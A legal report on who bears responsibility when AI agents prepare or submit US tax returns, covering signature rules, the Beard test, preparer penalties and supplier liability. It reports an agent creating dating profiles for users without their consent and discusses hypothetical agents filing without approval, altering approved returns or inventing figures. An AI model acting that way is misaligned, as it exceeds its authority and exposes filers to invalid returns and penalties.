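# Who is responsible when an AI agent files a legally binding document for someone

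## When does a document filed by an AI agent count as the filer's own act?

Tax returns, customs declarations, court pleadings and patent applications all determine the legal position of the filer, the person in whose name they are submitted. Filers have long written these documents themselves or paid a professional to do it. AI systems now do part of the work, and some can operate the website used to submit the document. An AI filing agent is an AI system that completes an official document and takes steps to submit it, rather than only answering questions about it.

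US federal income tax has the most developed law on what happens when such a document is wrong, late or unauthorised. Americans work out their own tax and report it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), usually with software or a paid preparer, and courts have dealt with the resulting errors for decades. Before deciding who was at fault for a bad return, though, a court has to decide whether the filer made a return at all.

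### What the systems do, and who presses "submit"

Products sold as tax AI differ in how close they come to submitting a return. Chatbots that only advise are the furthest from it. In April 2026, Intuit connected its TurboTax software to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. According to Intuit TurboTax (2026), the service gives tax estimates, refund projections and a checklist of documents to gather. Users of a similar app in OpenAI's ChatGPT continue in TurboTax where they left off and file there.

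*Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an October 2026 product that computes a tax return. It imports tax documents and can pre-fill the return from financial data already on hand. AI tools help, but the filing process is self-guided, so the user submits the return.

A third group drafts for professionals. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, which OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built for a network of accounting firms. The system processed 7,000 returns in its pilot season. Accountants upload a client's papers, the system turns them into a draft in the firm's tax software, and the accountants correct it and approve the final filing. TaxGPT's Tax Prep Agent automates more steps. According to *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* (Bramwell, 2026),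 it opens the firm's tax software through a browser, types in the data and runs the error checks. A second agent then compares the result with the source documents and flags sensitive items, and a certified public accountant signs off.

Some consumer products draft documents without involving a professional. Perplexity's Computer for Taxes, launched in April 2026, asks the user questions and prepares a return on official IRS forms, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns*. It does not file the return, and PYMNTS adds that the product cannot take legal responsibility for errors.

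Agents that operate a filing website are the newest kind, and the evidence on them is thin. *The Last Human Hand* is a tax and bookkeeping worker's personal account of using Claude Cowork, an agent that can control a browser, to fill in forms on an e-filing site on deadline day, April 15, 2026. Under the rule "Drive, don't decide", the agent stopped and asked whenever a choice had tax consequences. The worker reviewed every line before the return went in, but the account does not record whose click sent it. Two suppliers are more explicit about who submits the return. April, an agent that works through the FreeTaxUSA website, pauses so that the user can check every field and press submit. On Instead's *Tax Filing* page, the user clicks "file" and the agent handles the rest.

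None of these accounts describes a return filed without a person's approval. The possibility still matters because agents have overstepped in other settings. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), the assistant OpenClaw set up dating profiles for users, sometimes without their knowledge or consent. A program that can open an account in someone's name can already do most of what filing a return in that name requires.

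### The parties, and what each can lose

As many as seven parties may be involved in one tax return. The filer owes the tax. A tax return preparer is, roughly, someone who prepares the return for pay. The supplier offers the software or agent to the filer, and the model developer, often a different company, trains the language model inside it. For example, the tax company Aiwyn lets people use its tax engine inside Anthropic's Claude. They provide their wage statements and get back a completed Form 1040, the main individual return. In its listing for *Aiwyn Tax (formerly Column Tax)*, Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools outside developers offer and cannot verify that those tools will work as intended. When a tax professional files for a client, an electronic return originator (ERO), often the preparer's own firm, starts the submission. A transmitter then sends the electronic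 return to the receiving authority, here the IRS. One company can fill several of these roles.

An error on a tax return can lead to three separate charges. Suppose an agent overlooks some income and the return understates the tax by $10,000. The filer owes that $10,000 plus interest, whoever made the mistake. The filer may also owe an accuracy-related penalty, normally 20% of the underpaid tax, or $2,000 here, unless they show reasonable cause and good faith. Any penalty on the preparer or another helper has its own tests, and paying it doesn't reduce what the filer owes. Arguments about who is "responsible" for an AI system's mistake often treat these charges as one. A legislature could reassign the penalties, and a supplier could promise to reimburse its customers, but the tax is based on the filer's income and would have been due even if no software had been used.

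### Signing under penalties of perjury

The Internal Revenue Code's *Signing of returns and other documents* provisions require the filer to declare in writing that a tax return is made under the penalties of perjury. On Form 1040, the filer declares that he or she has examined the return and believes it to be true, correct and complete. The Code gives approved electronic methods of signing the same force as ink, including in criminal cases. It also makes a name on a return prima facie evidence that the person signed it, so a court will assume the signature is real until someone shows otherwise.

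A filer signs an electronic return with a five-digit personal identification number (PIN). The IRS's *Topic no. 255, Signing your return electronically* describes two ways to do this. With the self-select method, the filer chooses the PIN and proves their identity with their date of birth and either the adjusted gross income or the PIN from the previous year's return. With the practitioner method, the filer signs Form 8879, which authorises a tax professional to enter or generate the PIN.

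IRS rules let someone other than the filer enter the PIN, but on narrow terms. IRS guidance on the self-select method allows an ERO, or the ERO's software, to create the PIN if the filer agrees. The ERO must copy five key figures from the return onto Form 8879 before the filer signs it, and must hold the signed form before sending the return. If the ERO prepared the return, the filer has to review it first. Reading the PIN over the telephone is not enough without the form. One spouse may not choose and enter the other's PIN, even on a joint return.

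All of this assumes that the filer is dealing with a professional. The guidance has no rule for an AI agent that runs on the filer's own computer and types the PIN into consumer software. One could treat such an agent like the spouse, as someone else who may not enter the number, or like a password manager that fills in a box, in which case the only question is whether the filer meant the number to be a signature. Federal law leans towards intention. *Chief Counsel Advice 201650019* (2016) notes that a "signature" in federal statutes includes a mark that the person making it intended as one. It also identifies a practical weakness in electronic signatures, which is that the signer may later disown them.

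### The Beard test, and a return nobody approved

Courts decide whether a document is a return at all with a test from the U.S. Tax Court's *Robert D. Beard v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1984). Beard had reworded a printed Form 1040 to make his wages look untaxable. The court held that a valid return must meet four conditions:

1. It contains enough data to calculate the tax.
2. It purports to be a return.
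3. It is an honest and reasonable attempt to satisfy the tax law.
4. The taxpayer has executed it under penalties of perjury.

The answer can affect how long the IRS has to assess more tax. It generally has three years from filing, but The Tax Adviser's *Signing return still not optional* explains that a document must pass the Beard test to start that period. If the document fails, the IRS can assess the tax at any time, and the filer's return is late and becomes more overdue each month.

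An agent's return will normally meet the first two conditions. The third could be a problem if the agent invented figures to fill gaps in the records, and there is no settled rule on whose honesty would count if the filer didn't know. The fourth condition causes most of the difficulty.

When a filer reads the finished return, approves it and tells the agent to send it, the filing should clearly count as the filer's own act, because the filer has adopted the contents and meant to sign. The case is different if the agent alters the return after that approval. *Tax Return Preparer's Alteration of a Return* (Fuller, 2011), an IRS legal memorandum, addresses human preparers who waited until clients had signed Form 8879, then inflated the refund and kept the difference. Fuller concluded that the altered return was invalid, because the IRS never received the return the client approved, and the one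 it did receive was not the client's. The memorandum concerns fraud, but that reasoning does not depend on the preparer's motive. It would seem to cover an agent that "corrects" a deduction after sign-off, or one that repairs a rejected return and resends it with different figures without asking the filer. It is less clear whether a trivial fix, such as correcting a mistyped postcode, would also invalidate the return.

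If the agent submits without approval, the fourth condition is not met. The closest comparison is identity theft. Journal of Accountancy summarises advice from IRS lawyers that a thief's return is invalid because the true taxpayer did not file it or consent to it, and because it lacks a valid signature. An agent's unapproved filing involves no criminal purpose, but it also lacks the filer's consent and signature.

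In *Herbert C. Elliott v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), the U.S. Tax Court considered a return that a lawyer had signed for a client without a written power of attorney. The lawyer submitted it on time, on October 17, 1991, and wrote that he was acting under a power of attorney. The IRS sent the form back and asked for the document, and the papers then sat in a file until July 1993. In October 1995, the IRS sent Elliott a notice claiming $6,237 in tax and a $647 addition for late filing. Elliott replied that the three-year limit on assessing the tax had expired. The court held that the three years had never begun because the 1991 form was not a valid return, and it upheld the late-filing charge. It observed that taxpayers may entrust filing to an agent but do so at their own risk.

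Nothing in the opinion suggests that Elliott objected to the filing. The return was invalid because the signer's authority took the wrong form. According to The Tax Adviser's *Power of attorney and declaration of representative*, the regulation at issue lets a representative sign only if the taxpayer is ill or injured, has been abroad for at least 60 days before the deadline, or has IRS permission for some other good cause. A power of attorney must also accompany the return. If an AI program were an "agent" in this sense, almost no return it signed would be valid, even if the filer wanted it sent, so filers are better off if the law treats the program as a tool.

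In the hardest case, which falls in between, a filer gives the agent a PIN, says "file my taxes when they're ready" and never looks at the result. The filer wanted a return filed but has not sworn to the one that was. *Elliott* describes an older appeals court decision, *Miller v. Commissioner* (1956), which upheld a return that a wife had signed in her husband's name, on his spoken instruction and in front of their accountant. *Miller* would help the filer, but the Tax Court confined it to an earlier version of the tax code. The IRS also refuses to accept a spoken PIN without Form 8879, which suggests that giving someone the PIN is not the same as signing. But people often sign returns without reading them, and those returns still count. A court could reasonably rule either way.

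A filer also cannot wait and see which answer turns out cheaper. The Code presumes that the signature is genuine, and *Elliott* describes an earlier case in which a taxpayer tried to disown a return and lost because the taxpayer could not prove that the signer lacked authority. Later conduct can matter too. Courts have treated a joint return as valid when one spouse signed for both and the other tacitly agreed, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Missing signature on tax return*. A filer who finds an unapproved return, says nothing and spends the refund would be in a poor position to call it void later. Objecting at once, filing a signed return and producing the agent's activity log would make that claim much stronger.

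IRS software's acceptance or rejection of a return does not determine whether the return is valid. In *Robin J. Fowler v. Commissioner* (2020), the U.S. Tax Court considered a return that the software had rejected because it lacked an anti-fraud number (IP PIN). Fowler resubmitted it with the number six months later, and the software accepted it, but the court started the three-year limitation period from the rejected version. Journal of Accountancy's *Missing IP PIN does not toll limitation period* reports that the rejected version met the Beard conditions and that Fowler's practitioner PIN was a valid signature. By the same logic, an "accepted" message shown to an AI agent does not prove that the filer has made a return.

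### Why a program's acts belong to its user

Outside tax, American law is fairly settled on who acts when a program acts. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law on acting through others, states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Agency is a relationship between persons in which one agrees to act for the other and owes duties in return, and a program cannot agree to anything or pay damages. The Restatement therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw.

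The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, reaches a similar result for commercial transactions. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of the terms. The reasoning is that a business that sets its computer to reorder stock has chosen to use it, can switch it off and benefits from it, and that suppliers could hardly trust an automated order if the business were free to disown it.

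These rules were written for contracts and apply only partly to government filings. The Uniform Act is state law and applies between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Congress and the IRS decide what counts as a signature on a federal tax return, and other bodies do the same for their own documents. For example, Journal of Accountancy's *E-filed Tax Court petition's completed signature block is valid* reports that the Tax Court, where taxpayers file petitions to dispute a tax bill, accepted the filled-in signature block from its own online petition generator.

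A contract needs outward agreement, which a machine can give on its owner's behalf, but a tax return also needs a person to swear that the contents are true as far as he or she knows. The law can treat the agent's click as the filer's, but that does not give the filer a belief about figures he or she has never seen. In *Elliott* the Tax Court defended the strict signature rules on related grounds, saying that they keep people from avoiding the civil and criminal liability that comes with the declaration.

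The instrument theory does not clearly support treating an unapproved filing as the filer's own act. If a pen rolls across a form and leaves a mark, its owner has not signed the form, though the owner may have to pay for the damage. Similarly, if an agent files a tax return too early or without permission, the return is probably not the filer's sworn act, but the filer is still responsible for the consequences, including a missed deadline. If a court sets aside an unauthorised purchase order, the buyer owes nothing, whereas after an unauthorised tax return the filer still owes the tax and still has to file a valid return.

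## What must paid tax preparers do, and what do they owe for errors?

A person paid to prepare someone else's tax return takes on legal duties of their own. A preparer who breaches them can owe the IRS a penalty, and some preparers can lose the right to represent clients before the agency. Congress and the Treasury wrote these rules with human preparers in mind. The rules already cover accountants who use AI systems to draft returns and are an obvious model for any future law on AI filing agents.

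### Who counts as a preparer

Section 7701(a)(36) of the Internal Revenue Code and its Treasury regulation define a tax return preparer as anyone who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return or refund claim for pay, or who employs others to do so (reprinted in Tax Notes, *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer*). The definition covers people who have no qualifications and people who work abroad (IRS, 2011). It excludes people who help for free, volunteers in IRS-sponsored programmes, and employees who prepare their employer's return.

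The signing preparer is the individual with primary responsibility for the overall accuracy of the return. An AI system cannot fill this role because the definition requires an individual. At a firm that uses TaxGPT's agent, the accountant who takes final responsibility for a return would normally be its signing preparer, even if they typed none of the figures.

Someone who never touches the form can also be a preparer, called a nonsigning preparer, if their advice determines a substantial portion of the return, as when a lawyer tells a client how to report a completed sale. Advice given before the sale usually doesn't count. The regulation exempts nonsigning preparers, but not signing ones, if the amounts involved total less than $10,000, or less than $400,000 and under 20% of the client's income. In one IRS example, an accountant who draws up a schedule with $4,000 of dividends and advises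 on a $5,000 medical deduction is not a preparer because the amounts are too small.

The regulation also excludes anyone who provides only typing, copying or other mechanical help. In its first example, a payroll agent processes wage data from a client's records, then signs and files the employment tax return. The agent gives no advice and exercises no judgement about the client's tax positions, so it is not a preparer. In the second, the agent also advises the client on whether its workers are employees or independent contractors, which makes it a preparer. Tax Notes reprints a similar example about an office employee who types client data into tax software and files the returns electronically. The employee's work is still clerical, even though it requires judging which field each figure belongs in.

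An AI system that copies figures from a wage statement into the matching boxes does much the same job as that employee. If it classifies a laptop as a business expense, it goes further and makes a substantive determination, which is a decision about how the law applies to the filer's facts. The program cannot be a preparer because it is not a person. Whether its supplier can be one is a separate dispute. An accountant who accepts the program's answer and signs the return has still prepared that return and is subject to the penalty rules.

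### The penalty for an unreasonable position

Section 6694 penalises preparers for the positions they take on a return. A position is a claim about how the law treats an item, for example that a trip to Florida was a business expense. The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 6694. Understatement of taxpayer’s liability by tax return preparer* contains a test that works in five steps:

1. The position must have led the return to understate the tax or overstate the refund.
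2. The preparer must have known about the position, or reasonably should have known.
3. The preparer owes nothing if there was substantial authority for the position.
4. Without substantial authority, the preparer still owes nothing if the position had a reasonable basis and the preparer disclosed it properly.
5. A preparer who fails both of those standards can still avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

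A position has substantial authority if the statutes, regulations and cases supporting it carry substantial weight compared with those against it. A position can meet this standard even if it would probably lose in court. Reasonable basis is a weaker standard, but a merely arguable position doesn't meet it. The rule is stricter for tax shelters and certain transactions that taxpayers must report to the IRS. For these, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.6694-2 Penalty for understatement due to an unreasonable position*, the preparer must reasonably conclude that the position has a better than even chance of success, and disclosing the position doesn't relax this requirement.

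A preparer usually discloses a position on Form 8275 or, where IRS rules allow, on the return itself. In one example from the regulation, an accountant includes Form 8275 in the finished return and owes no penalty, even though the client files without disclosing the position. In some cases a preparer can instead rely on having warned the client about penalties, but the warning must fit that client's facts, and the preparer must record it at the time. A general disclaimer is not enough, so a standard notice under a chatbot's answer that the chatbot can make mistakes would clearly fall short.

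A preparer who takes an unreasonable position owes the greater of $1,000 or 50% of the income from the work. The penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income if the preparer wilfully tried to understate the tax, or recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules. Congress raised the rate for wilful or reckless conduct from 50% to 75% in 2015, but some copies of the regulation still show 50%.

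| Preparer's fee | Unreasonable position | Wilful or reckless conduct |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |

Half of a $300 fee is $150 and three-quarters is $225, so the minimum amounts apply. The percentages determine the penalty only when the fee exceeds $2,000 for the lower penalty or about $6,667 for the higher one. If the IRS imposes both penalties on the same return, the preparer deducts what they paid for the lower penalty from the higher one, so the total for the $10,000 job is $7,500 rather than $12,500. Refunding the client's fee does not reduce the penalty, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.6694-1 Section 6694 penalties applicable to tax return preparers*.

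The penalty depends on the preparer's fee, not on how much tax went unpaid. If a return understates the tax by $10,000, a careless preparer who charged $300 owes $1,000, half the accuracy-related penalty the filer could owe. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog inside the IRS, has asked Congress every year since 2017 to raise preparer penalties and widen their scope, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026).

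AI could raise or lower these penalties. If it cuts the fee for a complicated return from $10,000 to $5,000, the lower penalty falls from $5,000 to $2,500, even though the tax at stake is the same. On cheap returns, the $1,000 minimum applies to each return, so a preparer who charges $300 and lets the same AI error through on 200 returns would earn $60,000 and could owe $200,000.

### What a preparer may take on trust

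Under the regulation in Tax Notes, paid preparers may rely in good faith on the information a client provides, without checking it against the client's books. But they must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete, or if the law allows a deduction only when certain facts or documents exist.

The regulation illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a client falsely tells a preparer that he gave real estate worth $50,000 to charity. The preparer claims the deduction without asking whether the client has the appraisal that the law requires, and owes a penalty. In the second, a preparer notices that a client has left out a bank's interest statement and asks about any other income. The client hands over the missing statement but doesn't mention another account. The preparer owes no penalty, because they asked a sensible question and had no reason to know about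 the other account.

The protection covers information from the client. If an AI system reads a $1,200 receipt as $12,000, the client never supplied the wrong figure, so the preparer would have to defend the error on some other ground.

The regulation lets a preparer rely on another adviser or "other party" whom the preparer has reason to think competent. In its example, an accountant uses an actuary's calculation of the limit on a pension deduction, and the figure looks reasonable but is wrong. The accountant owes no penalty, though the actuary may owe one if the calculation made up a substantial portion of the return. A preparer could argue that relying on a well-tested AI system should be treated the same way. The comparison is weak, because the IRS cannot penalise a program as it can an actuary, and the regulation has no rule for advice from software.

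The reasonable-cause defence depends on all the circumstances. Under the rules in Tax Notes, the defence is stronger if the provision was complex, the error was isolated or the amount was small. It is also stronger if the preparer's office normally follows sound procedures, such as using checklists and checking the previous year's return, and followed them for the return in question. The defence fails if a general review of the return would have revealed the error, or if the preparer repeated the same or similar errors on numerous returns.

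That last condition could be a serious problem for firms that run one AI system across their client list. A human reviewer might accept the same plausible misreading of a rule on 200 returns. Each might look excusable on its own, but the repetition would defeat the defence.

Within a firm, the IRS looks for the one individual with primary responsibility for the tax position. It starts with the signing preparer, who can try to show that a colleague was responsible. In a Tax Notes example, attorney A signs a return after taking advice from attorney B in the same firm, and the evidence may show that B should pay the penalty instead. If the advice had come from an AI system, there would be no attorney B to penalize, so A would owe the penalty unless someone else had supervised that part of the work.

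The firm itself pays only if its managers took part in or knew of the conduct, if it had no reasonable procedure for reviewing the position, or if it disregarded its own procedure wilfully, recklessly or through gross indifference. A firm that buys an AI drafting tool but has no process for checking its drafts would seem to meet the second condition.

A preparer who disputes the penalty can pay 15% of it within 30 days and claim a refund. If the IRS refuses, the preparer can sue in a federal district court, and the IRS generally cannot collect the rest until the case ends. The IRS must cancel the penalty if the client's tax turns out not to have been understated.

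### The checklist for credits, and court orders

Preparers must do more when a client claims certain benefits for families and students. Section 6695(g) of the Code requires them to establish that the client qualifies. SoFi's *What Is the Due Diligence Tax Preparer Penalty?* lists four groups of benefits:

- the earned income tax credit, for people on low and moderate incomes
- the child tax credit and related credits for dependants
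- the American opportunity tax credit, for college costs
- head-of-household status, which lowers the tax of some unmarried people who support a relative

The IRS teaches preparers four requirements. They must know enough about the client's situation, which means asking questions when an answer looks wrong or incomplete and writing down the replies. They must also complete a worksheet for the credit, keep the records, and fill in Form 8867, the due-diligence checklist submitted with the return.

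Open Exam Prep's *30.6 Preparer Penalties (Filing Specific)*, a study guide, gives the penalty as $650 for 2025 tax returns. The IRS adjusts it annually for inflation. The penalty applies separately to each benefit, so a preparer who ignores the checklist on a return that claims all four owes $2,600, more than eight times a $300 fee. The preparer can owe this even if the client was entitled to every benefit, because the penalty is for failing to check.

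An AI system can fill in Form 8867, but the form only records the preparer's checks. If the system ticks the boxes using last year's return and nobody asks where the child lived this year, the preparer has not done those checks. It is less clear whether a chatbot may conduct the interview. A preparer who read the transcript and followed up on odd answers would have a reasonable case that they had done the checks. They would also have a better record of the conversation than most preparers keep.

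Under section 7407, the government can also ask a federal judge to order a preparer to stop specific misconduct, such as inventing deductions. The judge can bar a repeat offender from preparing returns if a narrower order would not work. Wilfully preparing a false return is a crime, and GAO lists a maximum penalty for individuals of three years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

### Preparing a return is not "practice"

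Everything so far applies to anyone who prepares returns for pay. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules of conduct, covers fewer people. The statute behind it lets the Treasury regulate the practice of people who represent others before the department. "Practice" includes writing to the IRS for a client, giving some kinds of written advice and appearing at hearings. According to the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026), merely preparing a return is not practice, even for pay.

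The people entitled to practise are attorneys, certified public accountants (CPAs), enrolled agents (who generally qualify through an IRS examination) and two smaller groups of pension specialists. Circular 230 calls them practitioners and requires them to be competent, diligent and honest, and to avoid conflicts of interest. The IRS can censure, suspend or disbar those who break the rules, and can impose monetary penalties.

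In 2011, the IRS issued regulations requiring every other paid preparer to register, pass a competency test and take continuing education. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the IRS in *Loving v. IRS* (2014). It held that preparing returns is not practice, so the practice statute gave the IRS no power to license preparers. It also held that a representative is someone with authority to bind another person, which a preparer does not have. In a passage that the IRS quotes, the court wrote that "tax-return preparers are not agents."

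A paid preparer, like an AI program, is therefore not legally an "agent", though for a different reason. Preparing a return does not authorize the preparer to commit the client to it, so the client has to adopt the return unless they have separately granted that authority. *Loving* concerned regulatory power, so it does not settle who should pay for a mistake.

The ruling left most preparers outside Circular 230. More than 85 million individual taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO. About 870,000 preparers held a current IRS identification number in December 2025:

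| Group | Number | Does Circular 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys, CPAs, enrolled agents and other practitioners | 295,751 | Yes, when they practise before the IRS |
| No professional credential, but in the Annual Filing Season Program | 55,619 | Its main duties do, by consent |
| No professional credential and outside the programme | 519,306 | No |

The Annual Filing Season Program is a voluntary IRS program. Preparers who join must take continuing education and accept Circular 230's duties. In return, the IRS lists them in a public directory and lets them represent clients in audits of returns they prepared and signed. About two-thirds of registered preparers have no professional credential, and roughly 60% have no credential and have not joined the program. These figures exclude "ghost" preparers, who are paid to prepare returns but do not put a valid identification number on them.

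A few states set their own standards, but in most states anyone can prepare tax returns for money. GAO asked Congress in 2014 and again in 2022 to let the IRS set professional requirements for all paid preparers. As of February 2026, two bills that would let the Treasury regulate them were pending in Congress.

### The 2026 alert on AI

On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which enforces Circular 230, published guidelines on generative AI. In them, OPR explains how it thinks existing duties apply, without creating new ones. *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In* (Larry's Tax Law) identifies the document as Alert 2026-19, and *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full.

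A tax preparer's main duty when using AI is to review its work. Section 10.22 of Circular 230 requires practitioners to take care that returns and other papers are correct. OPR reads this to mean that they must thoroughly review anything an AI system produces, and verify the facts, citations and calculations, before it goes to the client or the IRS. Thrive's Tax AI meets this requirement because accountants correct each draft and approve the filing. An agent that files a return before the accountant sees it would break the rule. OPR does not say how thorough the review must be for a routine return with hundreds of entries. If the accountant has to redo every calculation, the software saves little time, but a quick look at the totals would hardly satisfy the rule.

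OPR gives similar guidance on written advice, which section 10.37 covers. Practitioners must base their advice on reasonable assumptions, verify any AI projections they rely on, check every citation and read the cases. OPR adds that relying on a system may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. The more workable reading is that practitioners must be able to confirm the system's answer from the law and the client's records, without relying on the system's own explanation. OPR's instruction to independently authenticate the facts and the law supports this reading. A literal reading could rule out every large language model, since nobody can fully trace how one arrives at an answer.

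The competence requirement in section 10.35 extends to AI, so practitioners must understand how a system produces its content, where errors or bias can arise and whether the output is suitable for an IRS matter. OPR had described technological competence as part of general competence a year earlier, in the IRS data security alert *How to Be a Careful WlSP(er)* (2025).

Section 10.36 applies to the people who run a firm's tax practice. OPR expects them to train staff, set rules for handling data and monitoring accuracy, vet outside AI products and document all of this. They can be disciplined under this section only if they acted wilfully, recklessly or with gross incompetence and there is a pattern of violations in the firm.

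OPR tells practitioners to use only secure AI systems that their firm has approved, and never to upload sensitive data to unsecured sites. Sections 6713 and 7216 of the Code also impose civil and criminal penalties on preparers, with or without credentials, who disclose or use tax return information without authority. An uncredentialed preparer who pastes a client's wage statement into a public chatbot could therefore face penalties even though Circular 230 does not apply. A separate federal data-protection rule requires professional preparers to have a written security plan, as the IRS explained in 2025.

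The advice on fees caused the most controversy. Section 10.27 bans unconscionable fees, and OPR wrote that billing for hours that AI had saved might break the rule, depending on the facts. It told practitioners to pass cost savings on to clients. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) objected that this ignored software and training costs, and that many firms now charge for the value of the work rather than the time it takes. The AICPA's chief executive, Mark Koziel, called the language "not authoritative", according to The Tax Adviser's *AICPA seeks IRS clarity on AI guidelines, CPA fees*.

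OPR has since softened its position. Its director told an AICPA conference that practitioners need not cut fees just because AI makes them more efficient, and that more guidance would follow, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Koziel's point about authority is fair and applies to the rest of the alert. The alert shows how OPR is likely to read Circular 230, which is what binds practitioners and which OPR enforces.

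Even that reading may be too broad, because OPR applies the duty of review to preparing returns, while the IRS accepts that merely preparing a return is not practice. A CPA who prepares returns and never represents clients before the IRS could argue that, under *Loving*, OPR has no authority over this work. The CPA would still be subject to discipline by a state licensing board and penalties under section 6694.

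The alert covers practitioners and the 55,619 uncredentialed preparers in the voluntary programme, because those preparers have agreed to Circular 230's duties. It does not cover the other 519,306 uncredentialed preparers, the companies that sell AI tools, or a filer who uses an agent at home. An uncredentialed preparer outside the programme has no duty under Circular 230 to understand the AI system or review its work. If that preparer signs an AI-drafted return without reading it, the IRS must rely on the penalties in the Code, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

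OPR merged with the Return Preparer Office on June 28, four days after the alert (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Sets Up New Tax Professional Management Office*). The Return Preparer Office runs the identification-number system for all paid preparers. The AICPA had warned that the merger would make it harder for the public to tell credentialed preparers from uncredentialed ones, according to The Tax Adviser. The merger gave the IRS no new power over uncredentialed preparers, because *Loving* rested on the wording of the practice statute, which only Congress can change.

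## What does the company behind the software or agent answer for?

The IRS's 2026 alert on AI does not cover the companies that sell AI tools, but they may still face the penalties for tax return preparers. In 1985, the IRS took the view that a software company can count as a return's preparer even if nobody at the company has seen the return. If that view still holds, the supplier of an AI filing agent could owe the government a penalty for the agent's mistakes. The filer's own claim against the supplier depends mostly on their contract, which the supplier writes.

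### The three rulings of 1985

A revenue ruling is the IRS's published opinion on how the law applies to a stated set of facts. In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), a company called X sold a program for completing the 1983 Form 1040. A customer, A, used it without any help from X. The program gave instructions for each entry, determined which deductions and credits A could claim, and printed the figures for every line. X had designed it for people who didn't know tax law.

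A had put some property into service that year and claimed depreciation on it. The program's calculation would have been right under the 1982 law, but X had not updated it for 1983, when Congress required taxpayers to subtract half of their investment credit from the property's cost before depreciating it. On a $10,000 machine with a 10% credit, A should have depreciated $9,500, but the program used $10,000. At a first-year rate of 15%, that makes the deduction $75 too high. The error is trivial on one return, but every customer with similar property would have had it.

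The IRS held that X was a preparer of A's return because X had put substantive tax instructions into the program, which determined how the depreciation rule applied to A's facts. This was so even though X's staff had neither reviewed the return nor entered any figures. The IRS relied on a regulation that treats someone as a preparer if their information and advice make completing the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter".

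Under the test at the time, X could therefore owe the section 6694 penalty for understating a client's tax if the error came from negligent or intentional disregard of the rules. It could also face prosecution for misusing customers' data. But the IRS excused X from signing the return, identifying itself, giving A a copy and keeping a record. The IRS found reasonable cause for these omissions because X "had no involvement with the actual preparation of the return".

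That excuse applies less well to an AI filing agent. X sold a program and played no further part, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers, feeds it the filer's documents and has it complete the form is involved in each return as it is prepared. It could easily keep a copy of the return and give the filer one. Signing would be harder, because the current regulation requires the signing preparer to be an individual.

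The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) dealt with the same depreciation error in a service for tax practitioners. The practitioner questioned the client, decided how to categorise income and which deductions to allow, and mailed a worksheet to the company, whose computer produced the return. The IRS treated both as preparers. The practitioner, who had primary responsibility for the return, signed it and had to give the client a copy. The company was subject to a penalty under section 6694 for the depreciation error and had to keep records of any preparers it employed. TaxGPT's arrangement with accounting firms looks similar. If its agent misapplied a depreciation rule and the accountant missed it, the IRS could pursue both on this reasoning.

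The last of the three, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-188* (1985), concerned a farmer-owned credit association that marketed a data-processing system. The system produced various documents for the association's members, including a completed Schedule F, the form for farm income. Members paid a standard fee whether or not they wanted the Schedule F. The IRS held that the association was a preparer, but only for members whose Schedule F made up a substantial portion of their return. An employee who decided which items members could deduct was also a preparer of those returns.

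### Do the rulings still hold?

The 1985 rulings interpret preparer regulations that the Treasury rewrote in December 2008, but they still seem to be valid. The IRS listed five notices that the new regulations made obsolete, and none of the rulings is among them. The sentence about mechanical or clerical completion in the old regulation (the IRS's *Income tax return preparer*) is also almost unchanged in the new one (the IRS's *§ 301.7701–15* (2011)).

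The IRS now says less about software, though. In an edition of its penalty manual from shortly before the 2008 rewrite, the IRS told examiners that software companies may be preparers and cited all three rulings. The definition in the current edition, *Preparer and Promoter Penalties* (2024), refers only to "various revenue rulings" and does not mention software companies. This may just be tidier editing, but the definition no longer prompts examiners to look at the software.

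The 2008 regulations also changed who pays the penalty. It now falls on the individual responsible for the tax position, according to the IRS's *Tax Return Preparer Penalties Under Sections 6694 and 6695* (2008). The firm pays as well only in limited cases, such as when it had no reasonable review procedure. An IRS lawyer read the rule for wilful and reckless conduct the same way in a 2018 email, according to Procedurally Taxing's *When Can An Entity Be Subject to Return Preparer Penalties?* (2018). The lawyer also cited a case in which a court treated a firm's sole owner as a preparer, but that owner had personally prepared many of the returns.

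To penalise X today, the IRS would first have to find the employee responsible for the depreciation rule, perhaps the analyst who specified it or their supervisor. It could then argue that X had no reasonable procedure for catching changes in the law. X's failure to catch an amendment that Congress had passed the year before would be good evidence of that.

A language model makes it harder to find a responsible person. While working through one filer's papers, it may produce a tax position that no employee has ever considered. Section 6694 penalizes a preparer only if the preparer knew of the position or reasonably should have known. A supplier knows of the position if its tests show that its agent often deducts the cost of commuting. A supplier that never tested the agent would say it didn't know, and the IRS would have to argue that any competent supplier would have tested it.

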